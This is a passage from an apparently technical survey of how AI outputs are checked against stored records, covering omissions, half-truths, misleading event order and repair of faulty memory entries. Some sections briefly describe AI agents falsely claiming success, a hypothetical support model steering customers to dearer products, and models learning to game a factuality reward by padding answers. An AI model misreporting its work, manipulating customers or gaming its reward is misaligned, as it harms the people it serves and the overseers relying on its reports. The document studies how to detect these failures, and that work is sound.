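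Language models can interpret such details better than fixed rules, but their reliability varies. Ghosh's fixed rules caught 27 of 55 shortcuts, while a Claude model reading the full log caught all 55. But in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 67% of 99 sampled claims as supported, while a person who checked them found only 36% supported. In Advani's tests, no model judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those judges, all older models, tended to accept confident closing messages as true.

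Specific instructions help newer models considerably. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports and access to the logs, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. With a simple request, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they told it which kinds of error to look for and required evidence for each verdict, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the model's verdicts.

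In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked afterwards. The file had not existed before, and the command normally creates it. The harness could settle such cases by recording which files each command changes.

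## Errors that a correct record cannot reveal

An output can pass the check and still mislead, even if every entry in the record is correct and the checker reads each one correctly. Checking against the record can catch a claim that conflicts with it, but can't establish whether a new claim is true when nothing in the record conflicts with it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*, call such a store an "arbiter of consistency" and not an "arbiter of fact".

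In one experiment, the language model Qwen-Plus had to schedule three jobs on three machines. A database rejected any schedule that used a machine for two operations at once or started an operation before the ones it depended on. All 20 of the model's schedules broke at least one of these rules and were rejected. A slow schedule that obeyed both rules would have passed, because neither rule concerned speed.

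In another test, a simple program replaced the model and scheduled 200 operations, moving 30% of them to random slots. The database rejected 45 operations and stored the other 155. Lin and colleagues call the result feasible, and it breaks no rules even though 45 operations are missing, because none of the rules required a complete schedule.

### Ten kinds of failure

Suppose a customer of the retailer asks about a kettle on 10 July 2026. The record contains these facts, all of them correct:

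```
kettle delivered:        2 July
time limit for returns:  14 days
condition for returns:   original box
kettle leaked:           4 July
kettle descaled:         5 July
reviews of this model:   10 with five stars, 30 with one star
blue kettle:             in stock
```

Each reply in the table is wrong or misleading, and the verdicts assume that the checker splits replies into atomic claims.

| Failure | Reply | Verdict | Reason |
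|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted value | "You have 60 days to return it." | not supported | the entry gives 14 days |
| Outdated premise | "You have 30 days to return it." | not supported | the 30-day entry covers only parcels delivered by 30 June |
| Invented detail | "The filter is stainless steel." | not addressed | no entry mentions the filter |
| Omission | "You can return it until 16 July." | supported | the date is right, and the check doesn't look for the missing condition |
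| Selective truth | "Ten customers gave it five stars." | supported | this is true, although 30 gave it one star |
| Misleading order | "You descaled the kettle. It leaked." | supported | both events happened, but in the opposite order |
| Invalid inference | "It leaked within two days, so all kettles of this model leak." | premise supported, conclusion not addressed | no entry covers the other kettles |
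| Wrong causal link | "You descaled it because it leaked." | supported if the splitting drops "because", otherwise not addressed | no entry gives the customer's reason |
| Unsuitable advice | "Keep using it until the new one arrives." | not addressed | no entry covers the safety of a leaking electric kettle |
| Concealed intention | "The blue kettle is in stock." | supported | this is true, but the model mentions it only to sell a dearer product |

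The check stops only the contradicted value and the outdated premise, and it stops the premise because an employee marked the old entry as superseded. Similarly, the dependency map in *Grounded Continuation* helped only with questions whose evidence had changed.

Errors in replies marked "supported" are the most dangerous because the operator has no reason to look at those replies again. An invented detail is easier to catch because the checker finds no entry for it, and the operator can decide in advance what to do with such claims.

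### Claims the record doesn't address

Blocking every claim without an entry would stop the invented steel filter, but it would also stop true statements that nobody had recorded, like many of those in the clinicians' summaries that VeriFact checked. People also find it hard to tell which claims lack an entry, as the clinicians' disagreement about unsupported claims showed.

The opposite policy is to let all such claims through, but a model may then build on an invented detail later in the conversation. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested how readily models do this by adding a premise to the questions in school maths problems that the problems didn't support. In one version the premise was useless for the calculation, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" In another it supplied a usable number, such as a price of $3 for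 each item.

When the premise was useless, one model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise gave the price, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. Across four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, the share of replies saying that the question had no answer was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the premise was usable. Models therefore seem less likely to flag an unsupported claim when they can use it to produce a wrong answer.

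The models weren't instructed to reject such premises, and a person who states a price usually wants the model to use it. The result is more worrying when the premise comes from a tool or another model. Screening questions before answering them didn't help the one small model Madiraju tried. When the model first had to label each question as one to answer, query or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%.

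The better policy depends on the subject of the claim. Let *q* be the probability that an unaddressed claim is false, *H* the harm of letting a false one through and *C* the cost of withholding a true one. Blocking is better if

```
q × H > (1 - q) × C
```

If a false promise of a refund does 20 times as much harm as withholding a true one, blocking such claims reduces harm once more than about 5% of them are false. A false remark about a kettle's filter might do only as much harm as withholding a true one, in which case more than half of such remarks would have to be false for blocking to reduce harm. The retailer could therefore require a record entry for every claim about deadlines, amounts and promises, and let through other claims the record doesn't address, with a label.

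### True events in a misleading order

Checking claims one at a time misses any meaning that comes from their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MontageLie, to measure this weakness. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing before the violence, Amy seems to have provoked it, although every event in the summary happened.

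The benchmark has 1,303 cases based on television transcripts and books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program rearranged them to a chosen degree:

```
shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events
```

The share of pairs of events in the wrong order was 80–90% at the easiest of four levels and 5–15% at the hardest, which for ten events means three to six of the 45 pairs. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event came after the ones before it.

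The table gives the chance, in percent, that each method scores a correct summary above a rearranged one. Guessing would give 50. All three methods ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, checking each claim | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| One judgement of the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, checking claims and order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

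FActScore did no better than guessing, as its design would suggest. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and then has the model sort the correct events twice, once as they happened in the source and once as the summary presents them. The final score is

```
score = a × E × (1 - shuffle degree) + (1 - a) × D
```

where *a* is the share of claims that describe events, *E* is the share of events that are correct and *D* is the share of descriptions that are correct.

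Suppose eight of a summary's ten claims are events and every claim is true. If 85% of the event pairs are in the wrong order, the summary should score 0.32, while the correct summary should score 1. Scores that far apart should be easy to distinguish, yet DoveScore reached only 69.1 at the easiest level, so the model must often have failed to sort the events correctly. Zheng and colleagues also say the sorting step most needs work. If only 10% of the pairs were in the wrong order, the score would be 0.92, and ordinary mistakes in checking the claims could hide a difference that small.

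GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current models would probably sort events better. Dates in the record also make the task easier. The checker could turn "You descaled the kettle. It leaked." into the additional claim that the descaling came first, and a program could reject that claim because the record dates the leak to 4 July and the descaling to 5 July. The check would have to use the order of events that the text implies rather than the order of its sentences, because an accurate account can start with the last event and then describe earlier ones.

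### Omissions

When an output omits a fact, the checker has no claim to examine. In three published audits of clinical notes that AI systems drafted from recorded consultations, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite these audits in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and test whether language models can find what a note leaves out. They started with notes that contained every important fact from the consultation, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others.

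Eight versions of a model judge compared the transcript with each note. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges ranked it below the correct version 79–94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Telling a judge to look for omissions made it more likely to flag any note, including complete ones. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes that had an omission and 32% of the complete ones.

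Searching for omissions worked better as a series of lookups. In the more elaborate method, a model lists the facts in the transcript and grades their importance without seeing the note. It then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The simpler method puts similar instructions into one prompt and gives the model room to reason.

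| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gave one overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The rule for combining the verdicts strongly affected how many flawed notes were caught. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The figures were close because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In a smaller test, flagging notes that missed any critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

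Both methods still missed most omissions. They did especially badly when the missing fact appeared under another heading in the note, but those misses matter less because a reader can still find the fact. Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some results. The single prompt's rule flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10. It failed on real notes from commercial products because only 56% of the notes that reviewers had cleared scored 10.

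The retailer has an easier task because it can decide in advance what a reply must contain. For example, it could require every reply that gives a return deadline to mention the original box. A checker would then look for that mention, much as the evaluation in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* looked for key facts that clinicians had listed. Such a rule catches only the omissions that somebody has anticipated.

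Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test for a missing fact by changing the source instead of searching the summary. They might change "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "nearly two thirds" and measure how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

```
effect = average log-probability of the summary's tokens, original source
       - average log-probability of the summary's tokens, changed source
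```

A summary that includes the fact should become less probable, while one that omits it should hardly be affected. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method gave the summary with the omission a higher omission score in 76–83% of comparisons, depending on the model. The best method that used only the text did so in 64%. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted that effect from a simpler version of the method, its success rate fell from 71–78% to 59–62%, so much of the signal may come from wording. The method also requires someone to choose which facts to test.

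### Half-truths

A half-truth is a true statement that leads the reader to a false conclusion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats half-truths as a limit of those methods, because a claim can be logically sound while readers infer more than the evidence supports. Arithmetic leaves less room for such inferences. The survey describes VeriFin, which uses a solver to compare financial claims with filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92.

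Models have difficulty explaining how half-truths mislead. In *RCMN* (2026), models given a message and some context could often tell how readers would interpret it, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on information it left out.

*Latent Causal Void* (2026) proposes looking for the missing fact in other reports from the same time. A language model compares each sentence of an article with those reports and describes what the sentence leaves out. A checker could do the same with the record's entries. For "Ten customers gave it five stars", it could retrieve every entry about reviews and find that 30 customers gave one star.

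The checker then has to decide whether the missing fact matters. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* proposes that missing context is a problem only if including it would change the verdict on the claim. That test works for claims that are unclear on their own, but it fails here, because the claim that ten customers gave the kettle five stars is true however the others rated it. The checker would have to apply the test to the conclusion a customer is likely to draw from the claim, that the kettle is good. The record doesn't contain that conclusion, so a model or a person has to guess it.

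### Evidence that doesn't establish the claim

A checker can also mark a claim "supported" by citing correct entries that don't establish it. Suppose the record shows that the kettle leaked and that the customer phoned the shop on 5 July to ask about descaling. A checker might cite both entries to support the claim "The customer phoned on 5 July about the leak", though neither shows that the call was about the leak.

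Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measure how often this happens. They use a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to calculate

```
licensed share = "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim
                 / all "supported" verdicts
```

Accuracy scores can hide cases where a model gives the right verdict but cites text that doesn't justify it. On DP, a collection where the evidence comes from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict for 67.4% of claims, but the text it cited justified only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts. In another case, a model correctly judged a claim true but cited a passage that gave a different date.

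Splitting a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how makes the evidence easier to inspect, but each part loses the context of the whole. Dey and Collomosse therefore have the model split the claim, find evidence for each part, and then reassess the evidence against the full claim. The table shows the effect for Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a collection of claims that each came with one piece of evidence.

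| Method | Accuracy | Licensed share |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.7% | 49.7% |
| Splitting into fixed parts | 61.1% | 50.5% |
| Splitting, then judging the full claim | 78.7% | 59.3% |

Across the ten comparisons in which splitting had lowered accuracy, the second judgement recovered about half the loss. The fixed questions caused much of that loss. When the same model split FEVER claims into atomic facts instead, its accuracy was 93.3%.

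A stricter system can raise the licensed share by approving fewer claims, so an operator needs to look at both licensed share and accuracy. Compared with no splitting, adding a final rule that could overturn weakly supported verdicts raised Llama's licensed share on DP from 28.9% to 81.5% but lowered its accuracy from 67.5% to 57.7%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for refunds.

The licensed share is itself a model's estimate. In a comparison with human labels, 97.8% of the verdicts the model counted as licensed were correct, but it identified only 79% of those it should have counted. The comparison used clean, single-sentence evidence, so the estimate may be less reliable for passages from several documents.

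Judging the full claim could also catch the wrong causal link in the kettle example, since the claim would still contain the word "because". It doesn't help when the cited text supports the claim but something outside that text makes the claim false. An entry that allows returns for 14 days supports "You can return the kettle until 16 July", even if the customer can't return it because they have thrown the box away. Dey and Collomosse leave this problem unsolved.

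Longer chains of reasoning are harder to judge. Madiraju gave models worked solutions to maths problems and asked whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78–99% of the solutions that had a necessary step deleted. Some of these verdicts are defensible, because a reader can often fill in the missing step. More troublingly, even the best model flagged only 29% of the solutions that contained an invented fact. A record would help here, because a checker that looked up each premise would find no entry for the invented one.

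### Training a model against the check

Developers can also use a factual check as a reward in training, but the model may then learn to exploit whatever the check does not cover. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering open questions. They used VeriScore to extract the claims in each answer and compare them with web search results.

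If the reward is simply the share of claims that are supported, an answer with one true claim earns as much as an answer with fifty, so the model has a reason to be brief. Rewarding the number of true claims invites padding instead. When the researchers asked one early model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law, and continued with many correct facts about that. Their final reward therefore has three parts:

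```
reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B
```

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that the search results support. *B* is 1 if another model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and relevance.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

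| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

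A developer who looked only at the two factual columns might choose the reward for precision and detail, even though it produced the least useful answers. The extra facts in those answers were true but often had little to do with the question.

Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter, but in the table, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims and made answers less relevant. The "+ 1" in the precision formula may explain the discrepancy. An answer with one supported claim scores 1/2 and an answer with ten scores 10/11, so this version of precision already discourages very short answers.

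Other rewards address different gaps. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards the model for including facts from a checklist, which discourages omissions. The checklist contains facts the original model could already state correctly, so the model gets no reward for including a fact it never knew. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each reasoning step that the evidence entails, as well as a correct final answer, which makes it harder to earn a high reward by reaching the right answer through invented steps.

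A retailer that trained its own support model would need to reward required content, relevance and correct order as well as accuracy. Each of these needs a judge, and the model can learn that judge's weaknesses, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic. The July 2026 version of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that training against one checking system may fit the model to that system's quirks. Chen and colleagues used different models for the final evaluation to reduce this risk, but no people checked the answers.

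None of these rewards depends on why the model chose one true statement over another. The retailer could test whether its support model steers customers towards more expensive products by repeating the same questions and changing only the profit margins in the model's context. If the model recommended the blue kettle more often when the kettle's margin was higher, that would be evidence of a motive that no single reply could reveal.

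## How a wrong entry reaches later answers, and how it is found and repaired

A faulty extraction can lead to a wrong answer even if every later step works properly. Suppose that on 6 January 2026, before the amendment, the extraction model copies the retailer's 60-day limit for reporting defects into the entry for returns, where the correct limit is 30 days.

```
6 January   written     returns: 60 days
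5 March     updated     returns: 60 days, in the original box
20 March    retrieved   top result for "How long do I have to return this?"
20 March    answered    "You have 60 days if you keep the original box."
            verdict     supported
```

The update in March added a true condition from the retailer's packaging rules but left the number unchanged. The entry now looks more reliable because it has a recent date and a second, genuine source. The search then found the right entry for the question, and the model repeated it accurately. An employee who reviews the answer sees a clear statement with a matching citation. Only the contract contradicts the answer, and no step after 6 January involved opening it.

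*KEEPER* (2026) uses "self-consistency bias" to describe how claims that are already wrong survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its memory. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an assistant whose memory holds photos as well as text. One entry labelled a picture of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked which photos showed frangipani, the assistant found this entry, cited it and returned the wallflower photo.

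### The stage where a failure begins

Jiang and colleagues divide the work of a memory system into writing, updating, retrieving and answering. A stage is faulty if a fact the answer needs is correct when it goes in and missing or wrong when it comes out. They attribute each failure to the earliest faulty stage.

The researchers' test system ran on a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly. For each failure, they corrected the output of one stage at a time and checked whether the system then answered correctly. They found the source of 394 failures this way.

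| Stage where the failure began | Share of the 394 failures |
|---|---|
| Writing | 18% |
| Updating | 10% |
| Retrieving | 34% |
| Answering | 38% |

Of the traced failures, 62% began before the model started its answer. The 73 untraced failures could have begun at any point, so the share for all 467 is between 52% and 68%.

Retrieval accounted for a large share of the errors partly because the system searched by similarity of meaning and normally passed at most six entries to the model. A record with exact keys should lose fewer facts during retrieval, so a larger share of its errors would come from writing and updating, where extraction already often goes wrong.

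### Planting known errors

Observed failures can't show how often errors cause harm, because they exclude harmless errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore planted errors, this time in a system running on a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. They chose questions the system had answered correctly and edited the entries containing the answer, either removing the needed fact (an omission) or replacing it with a plausible wrong value (a distortion). They kept an edit only if the edited entries no longer gave the right answer but could still be used to answer other questions about the same part of the conversation. The system then processed the rest of the conversation as usual, including all later updates.

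A change in wording can affect a model's later outputs even when the facts stay the same. To allow for this, the researchers ran each conversation again with a harmless control edit, which only reordered the sentences in the same entries. They measured the effect of an error as

```
effect = share of wrong answers after the planted error
       - share of wrong answers after the control edit
```

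| | Omission | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Edited entry retrieved for the question | 85% | 100% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the edited entry | 62% | 97% |

Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, compared with 25 for omissions. Almost every wrong answer caused by a distortion included a quotation from the false entry, so a reader who checked the citation would have found that it matched the entry.

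The test system's search rule probably helps explain the difference. If the model's answer cited no evidence that the system could find in the retrieved entries, the system fetched more entries and tried again. An omission can trigger this second search, which may find the missing fact elsewhere. A distortion gives the model something to cite, so the search ends with the wrong value.

Across all the planted errors that changed the memory, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact at the end of the conversation corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the control edit, and three stayed wrong. Without the controls, about a fifth of the wrong answers would have been wrongly attributed to the planted errors.

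Irrelevant entries did much less harm. In 320 tests, the researchers kept the correct evidence in the context but moved two similar-looking entries to the top of the results. The share of wrong answers was 8%, the same as when they moved two dissimilar entries there.

### Why a second entry protects

The damage depended heavily on whether the needed fact was available elsewhere in memory. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of error added to the share of wrong answers.

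| Planted error | Fact available nowhere else | Fact also in another entry or a stored image |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | +59 | +5 |
| Distortion | +68 | +10 |

Another copy was available for 62% of the omissions but only 44% of the distortions. If one had been available for only 44% of the omissions too, omissions would have added about 35 points overall instead of 25. More than half of the gap between the two kinds of error therefore came from the choice of cases.

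The table also overstates the protection. Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as available elsewhere if the system could still answer the question immediately after the edit. Whatever let the system answer those questions then, it was likely to answer most of them correctly at the end of the conversation too. But a second entry could plausibly protect a fact, because it shows the model the correct value and a program can detect a contradiction between two entries.

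The retailer could use this by extracting the return period twice, once from the contract and once from the returns page on its website. If one entry contained 60 and the other 30, a program could stop the check and alert an employee. This works only if the two entries don't contain the same mistake. If a model copied the second entry from the first, or misread the same clause twice, both entries would contain 60.

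### Searching backwards for the fault

Jiang and colleagues propose a system that looks for errors by working backwards from the answer. The model that built the memory lists up to four facts that the question requires, then looks for them in a fixed order. It doesn't receive the correct answer or any indication of whether its own answer was wrong.

| Where the model finds the needed fact | Stage at fault | Repair |
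|---|---|---|
| In the retrieved entries, but the answer doesn't follow from them | answering | answer again from those facts |
| In an entry that ranked too low in the search | retrieving | add that entry and answer again |
| Only in an earlier version of an entry | updating | rebuild the entry from its versions and the original conversation |
| Nowhere, or only in a wrong form | writing | rewrite the entry from the original conversation |

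The model has to point to where it found each fact, and the system accepts a diagnosis only if the evidence is there. In an earlier version without these separate checks, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, showed it the history of the memory and asked which stage had failed. In 74% of 215 failures, it first blamed the answering stage. Excluding yes-or-no questions, the repairs that followed fixed 32% of the failures, barely more than the 31% fixed by answering again more carefully. Checking the stages one at a time raised the repair rate to 60%.

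Separate checks can catch an omission that the model misses when it reviews its own answer. In one original conversation, the assistant had said that placing warehouses near airports could cut delivery times by 20–40%. The researchers deliberately removed the figure from the entry, leaving only "by a significant amount". When asked how much time this could save, the system answered "A significant amount". The model reviewed this answer and found no fault because it matched the entry. A separate check found that the figure was missing from the entry, so the system reread the original conversation and restored it.

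The 60-day entry would probably pass all these checks. The question requires a time limit, a retrieved entry gives one, and the answer agrees with it, so the search ends at its first step, before reaching the contract. In the experiments, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the planted distortions unless it was told that its answer was incorrect. Jiang and colleagues conclude that errors that are consistent across the memory probably need a signal from outside it. At the retailer, this signal could come from a customer who complains or an employee who regularly compares entries with the contract.

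### What the repairs achieved

On the 1,711 questions, repair raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It fixed 94 of the 467 wrong answers and made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. The largest gain was on questions about whether a statement conflicts with the conversation, where accuracy rose from 45.7% to 72.8%. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.6% on questions the system should have declined to answer, because repeated attempts to find evidence sometimes led it to replace a correct refusal with an answer.

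On a second benchmark, with 195 questions, repair fixed ten answers and spoiled three, a difference small enough to be chance.

A simpler system, which stored the conversation unprocessed and searched it directly, came close to the same result on the first benchmark, answering 75.2% of the questions correctly. This shows that a system can avoid many errors in writing and updating entries by keeping the original text. The comparison doesn't show which design is better, because the simpler system used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion.

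Jiang and colleagues also added their repair method to an existing memory system called A-Mem. Accuracy on the first benchmark rose from 65.8% to 67.3%, but an alternative that reconsidered the answer without looking for the faulty stage reached 67.7%. On the second benchmark, their method scored 47.7% and the alternative 45.6%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying again rather than from finding the right stage.

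Their diagnosis figures also call for caution. In a test with 247 planted errors, the model had up to five rounds and learned after each one whether its answer was wrong. It named the correct stage in at least one round in 67% of cases, with only four stages to choose from, and recovered the right answer in 62%.

The experiments also discarded each repair before the next question, so they don't show whether a repaired entry helps with later questions or whether repairs gradually add new errors to the memory. A model's repair to a fixed record should therefore pass the same test as any other rewritten entry.

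### Errors that return through the conversation

An error that has already appeared in a chat stays there after the entry is corrected. If the retailer's chatbot has promised 60 days, the customer may next ask, "Since I have until May, can I wait for the new model?" The question contains the error, and the model may accept it even after the record has changed.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how much of an error's influence travels by each path. They wrote 144 dialogues of 15 turns each, on topics such as a user's plans, preferences and routines. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct version or one with a single false statement. They could give either version to the program that updates the memory and either version to the model that played the user, which made four runs possible.

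| Run | Reply used to update the memory | Reply used to write the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | correct | correct |
| Memory only | false | correct |
| Question only | correct | false |
| Both | false | false |

After this one change, each conversation continued by itself for 12 turns. The effect of each path is a difference between two runs:

```
memory effect   = error rate in "memory only" - error rate in "clean"
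question effect = error rate in "question only" - error rate in "clean"
total effect    = error rate in "both" - error rate in "clean"
```

The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3. In the first turn after the error, the total effect on ordinary replies was 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. By the twelfth turn it had fallen to 4 and 7. Much of this decline happened because the conversation had moved on to other subjects. Asking directly about the altered fact could still bring out the error after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. An operator who samples recent replies could therefore conclude too early that an error is gone.

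The memory path generally had the larger and more lasting effect. The error gradually disappeared from memory when the system rewrote a single summary after every turn, but it stayed when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. A fixed record is more like the second kind of memory, so its wrong entries will stay until somebody corrects them.

### Repairing the memory and the conversation

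Xiao and colleagues then tested three repairs with Qwen. Shortly before the third turn after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to their state in the clean run. They then asked direct questions about the altered fact in the remaining turns. The middle column shows how much more often the error appeared than in the clean run.

| Repair | Remaining effect, in percentage points | Reduction |
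|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Question | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The question repair replaced the earlier dialogue and the assistant's last reply, which in effect removed the error from the working context. The reductions from each repair alone add up to almost the reduction from both together, so in this test the two repairs removed largely separate parts of the problem.

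The experiment makes repair look more effective than it would be in practice, for two reasons. First, the researchers could copy the memory from a parallel run without the error, while an operator has to work out what the correct memory would have contained. Second, they kept only the dialogues in which the false statement had entered the memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). Real systems don't store every false reply, so the share of errors that travel through memory may be smaller. If a record ignores the assistant's own statements, errors that begin in a reply should not reach later answers through it, although the model can still repeat them from the conversation.

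If the error began in the record, the retailer would have to correct both the record and any open chats in which the model had used the wrong entry. After changing 60 days to 30 in the record, it could have the software add a correction to each of those chats. The retailer can find them in the session log if the log stores which entries each reply used.

### Tracing the faulty operation

Stages such as "updating" are too broad for a developer who has to decide which instruction or piece of code to change. In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore trace failures to single operations. They added logging commands to four memory systems so that each run produced an execution graph, which contains every operation, such as a model call or a search, and all the data it read or wrote. Links show, for example, which message led to an entry, which update later changed it and which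 answer used it. An average graph had about 2,300 nodes and 3,600 links.

The aim is to find the "earliest decisive faulty operation". An operation meets this description if

```
it produced a wrong output,
everything it depended on was correct, and
correcting its output would have led to the right answer,
  assuming that every later step worked perfectly
```

If several operations qualify, the earliest one counts. In the 60-day example, this is the extraction on 6 January. The later update, search and answer all handled their input correctly.

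Deng and colleagues defined seven types of error. Five arise in the memory system, during extraction, updating, deletion, retrieval or the final response. The other two are mistakes in the test itself, where the reference answer is wrong or the grading model makes an error.

Researchers examined apparent failures until they had 40 caused by each of four memory systems, or 160 in total. They also found 70 with other causes, of which 67 came from faulty test questions or reference answers and three from the grading model. Since almost a third of the apparent failures were not caused by the memory systems, an operator should check a reported error against the source before changing the entry. Otherwise, the change could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

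In their first, independent round, pairs of annotators disagreed about the cause at rates ranging from 3% to 46%. They settled the remaining cases by majority vote or discussion.

### How well a model finds the fault

Deng and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to diagnose the 160 failures with three methods. In each case the model had the correct answer to the question, which an operator often doesn't have.

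| Method | Correct type of error | Correct operation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log in one piece | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| Follow links in the graph | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Search the log for keywords | 53.8% | 46.3% |

Even the best method identified the faulty operation in fewer than half the cases. Reading the log in one piece did worst, partly because the logs were too long. The researchers kept only the last 600,000 tokens, which removed many of the early operations where errors began.

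Keyword search was the most accurate overall and used the fewest resources, but the model tended to jump to operations near the end, which works when the fault is in retrieval or in the response. Following links did slightly better for Mem0, at 59.2% compared with 55.0%, and more of Mem0's errors begin during extraction and updating. A wrong entry in a fixed record is also an early error, so links from sources to entries and from entries to answers should help find it.

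Telling the model which source messages contained the answer also raised the share of correctly identified operations, from 44.2% to 54.2% on the three systems that did not simply keep the whole conversation in context. Adding a short description of how the system worked raised the share to 58.3%. A record that links every entry to its source passage would give the model much of this information from the start.

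### Repairing the instructions that write entries

A diagnostic method that makes mistakes can still be useful if it identifies the right prompts often enough. Deng and colleagues used their method to improve three prompts in Mem0, which control extraction, updating and answering. After each failure, the method identified a faulty operation and another program rewrote only the prompts involved in it. Three rounds of this, each on a different long conversation, raised accuracy on seven other conversations from 59.1% to 66.7%.

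When the researchers rewrote the prompts without this diagnosis, accuracy fell to 44.7%. The comparison exaggerates the value of accurate diagnosis, because the program rewriting the prompts had to change all three but was given only the final answering step, not what the extraction and updating prompts had done. The result is still a reason not to change a working prompt on the basis of wrong answers alone.

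The errors in Mem0 also show why the old versions of an entry matter. In three cases, an update replaced a correct entry with a faulty one that still looked reasonable. One update changed an artwork's date from August, which was correct, to October. Another merged two visits to different car shows into one. A third shortened "User has opened their own car maintenance shop" until the entry no longer mentioned cars.

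Better prompts can prevent such errors in new entries but can't restore facts in old ones. The operator has to extract the facts again from the original sources using the improved prompts, or recover them from earlier versions of the entries.

### Conclusions drawn from the wrong entry

Other entries may depend on the wrong one. For example, deadlines calculated from the 60-day rule stay in the record after an employee corrects the rule, just as they do after a delivery date changes.

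Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how conclusions drawn from a false fact affect answers after the fact is corrected. They gave an assistant invented facts about a supply chain, some of them false, had it store conclusions drawn from them, and later corrected the false facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of 462 related questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the conclusion was removed. The longer the researchers waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions depended on it and the less correcting the fact alone helped.

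Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong after the correction, so a system that withdraws every dependent conclusion does a lot of unnecessary work.

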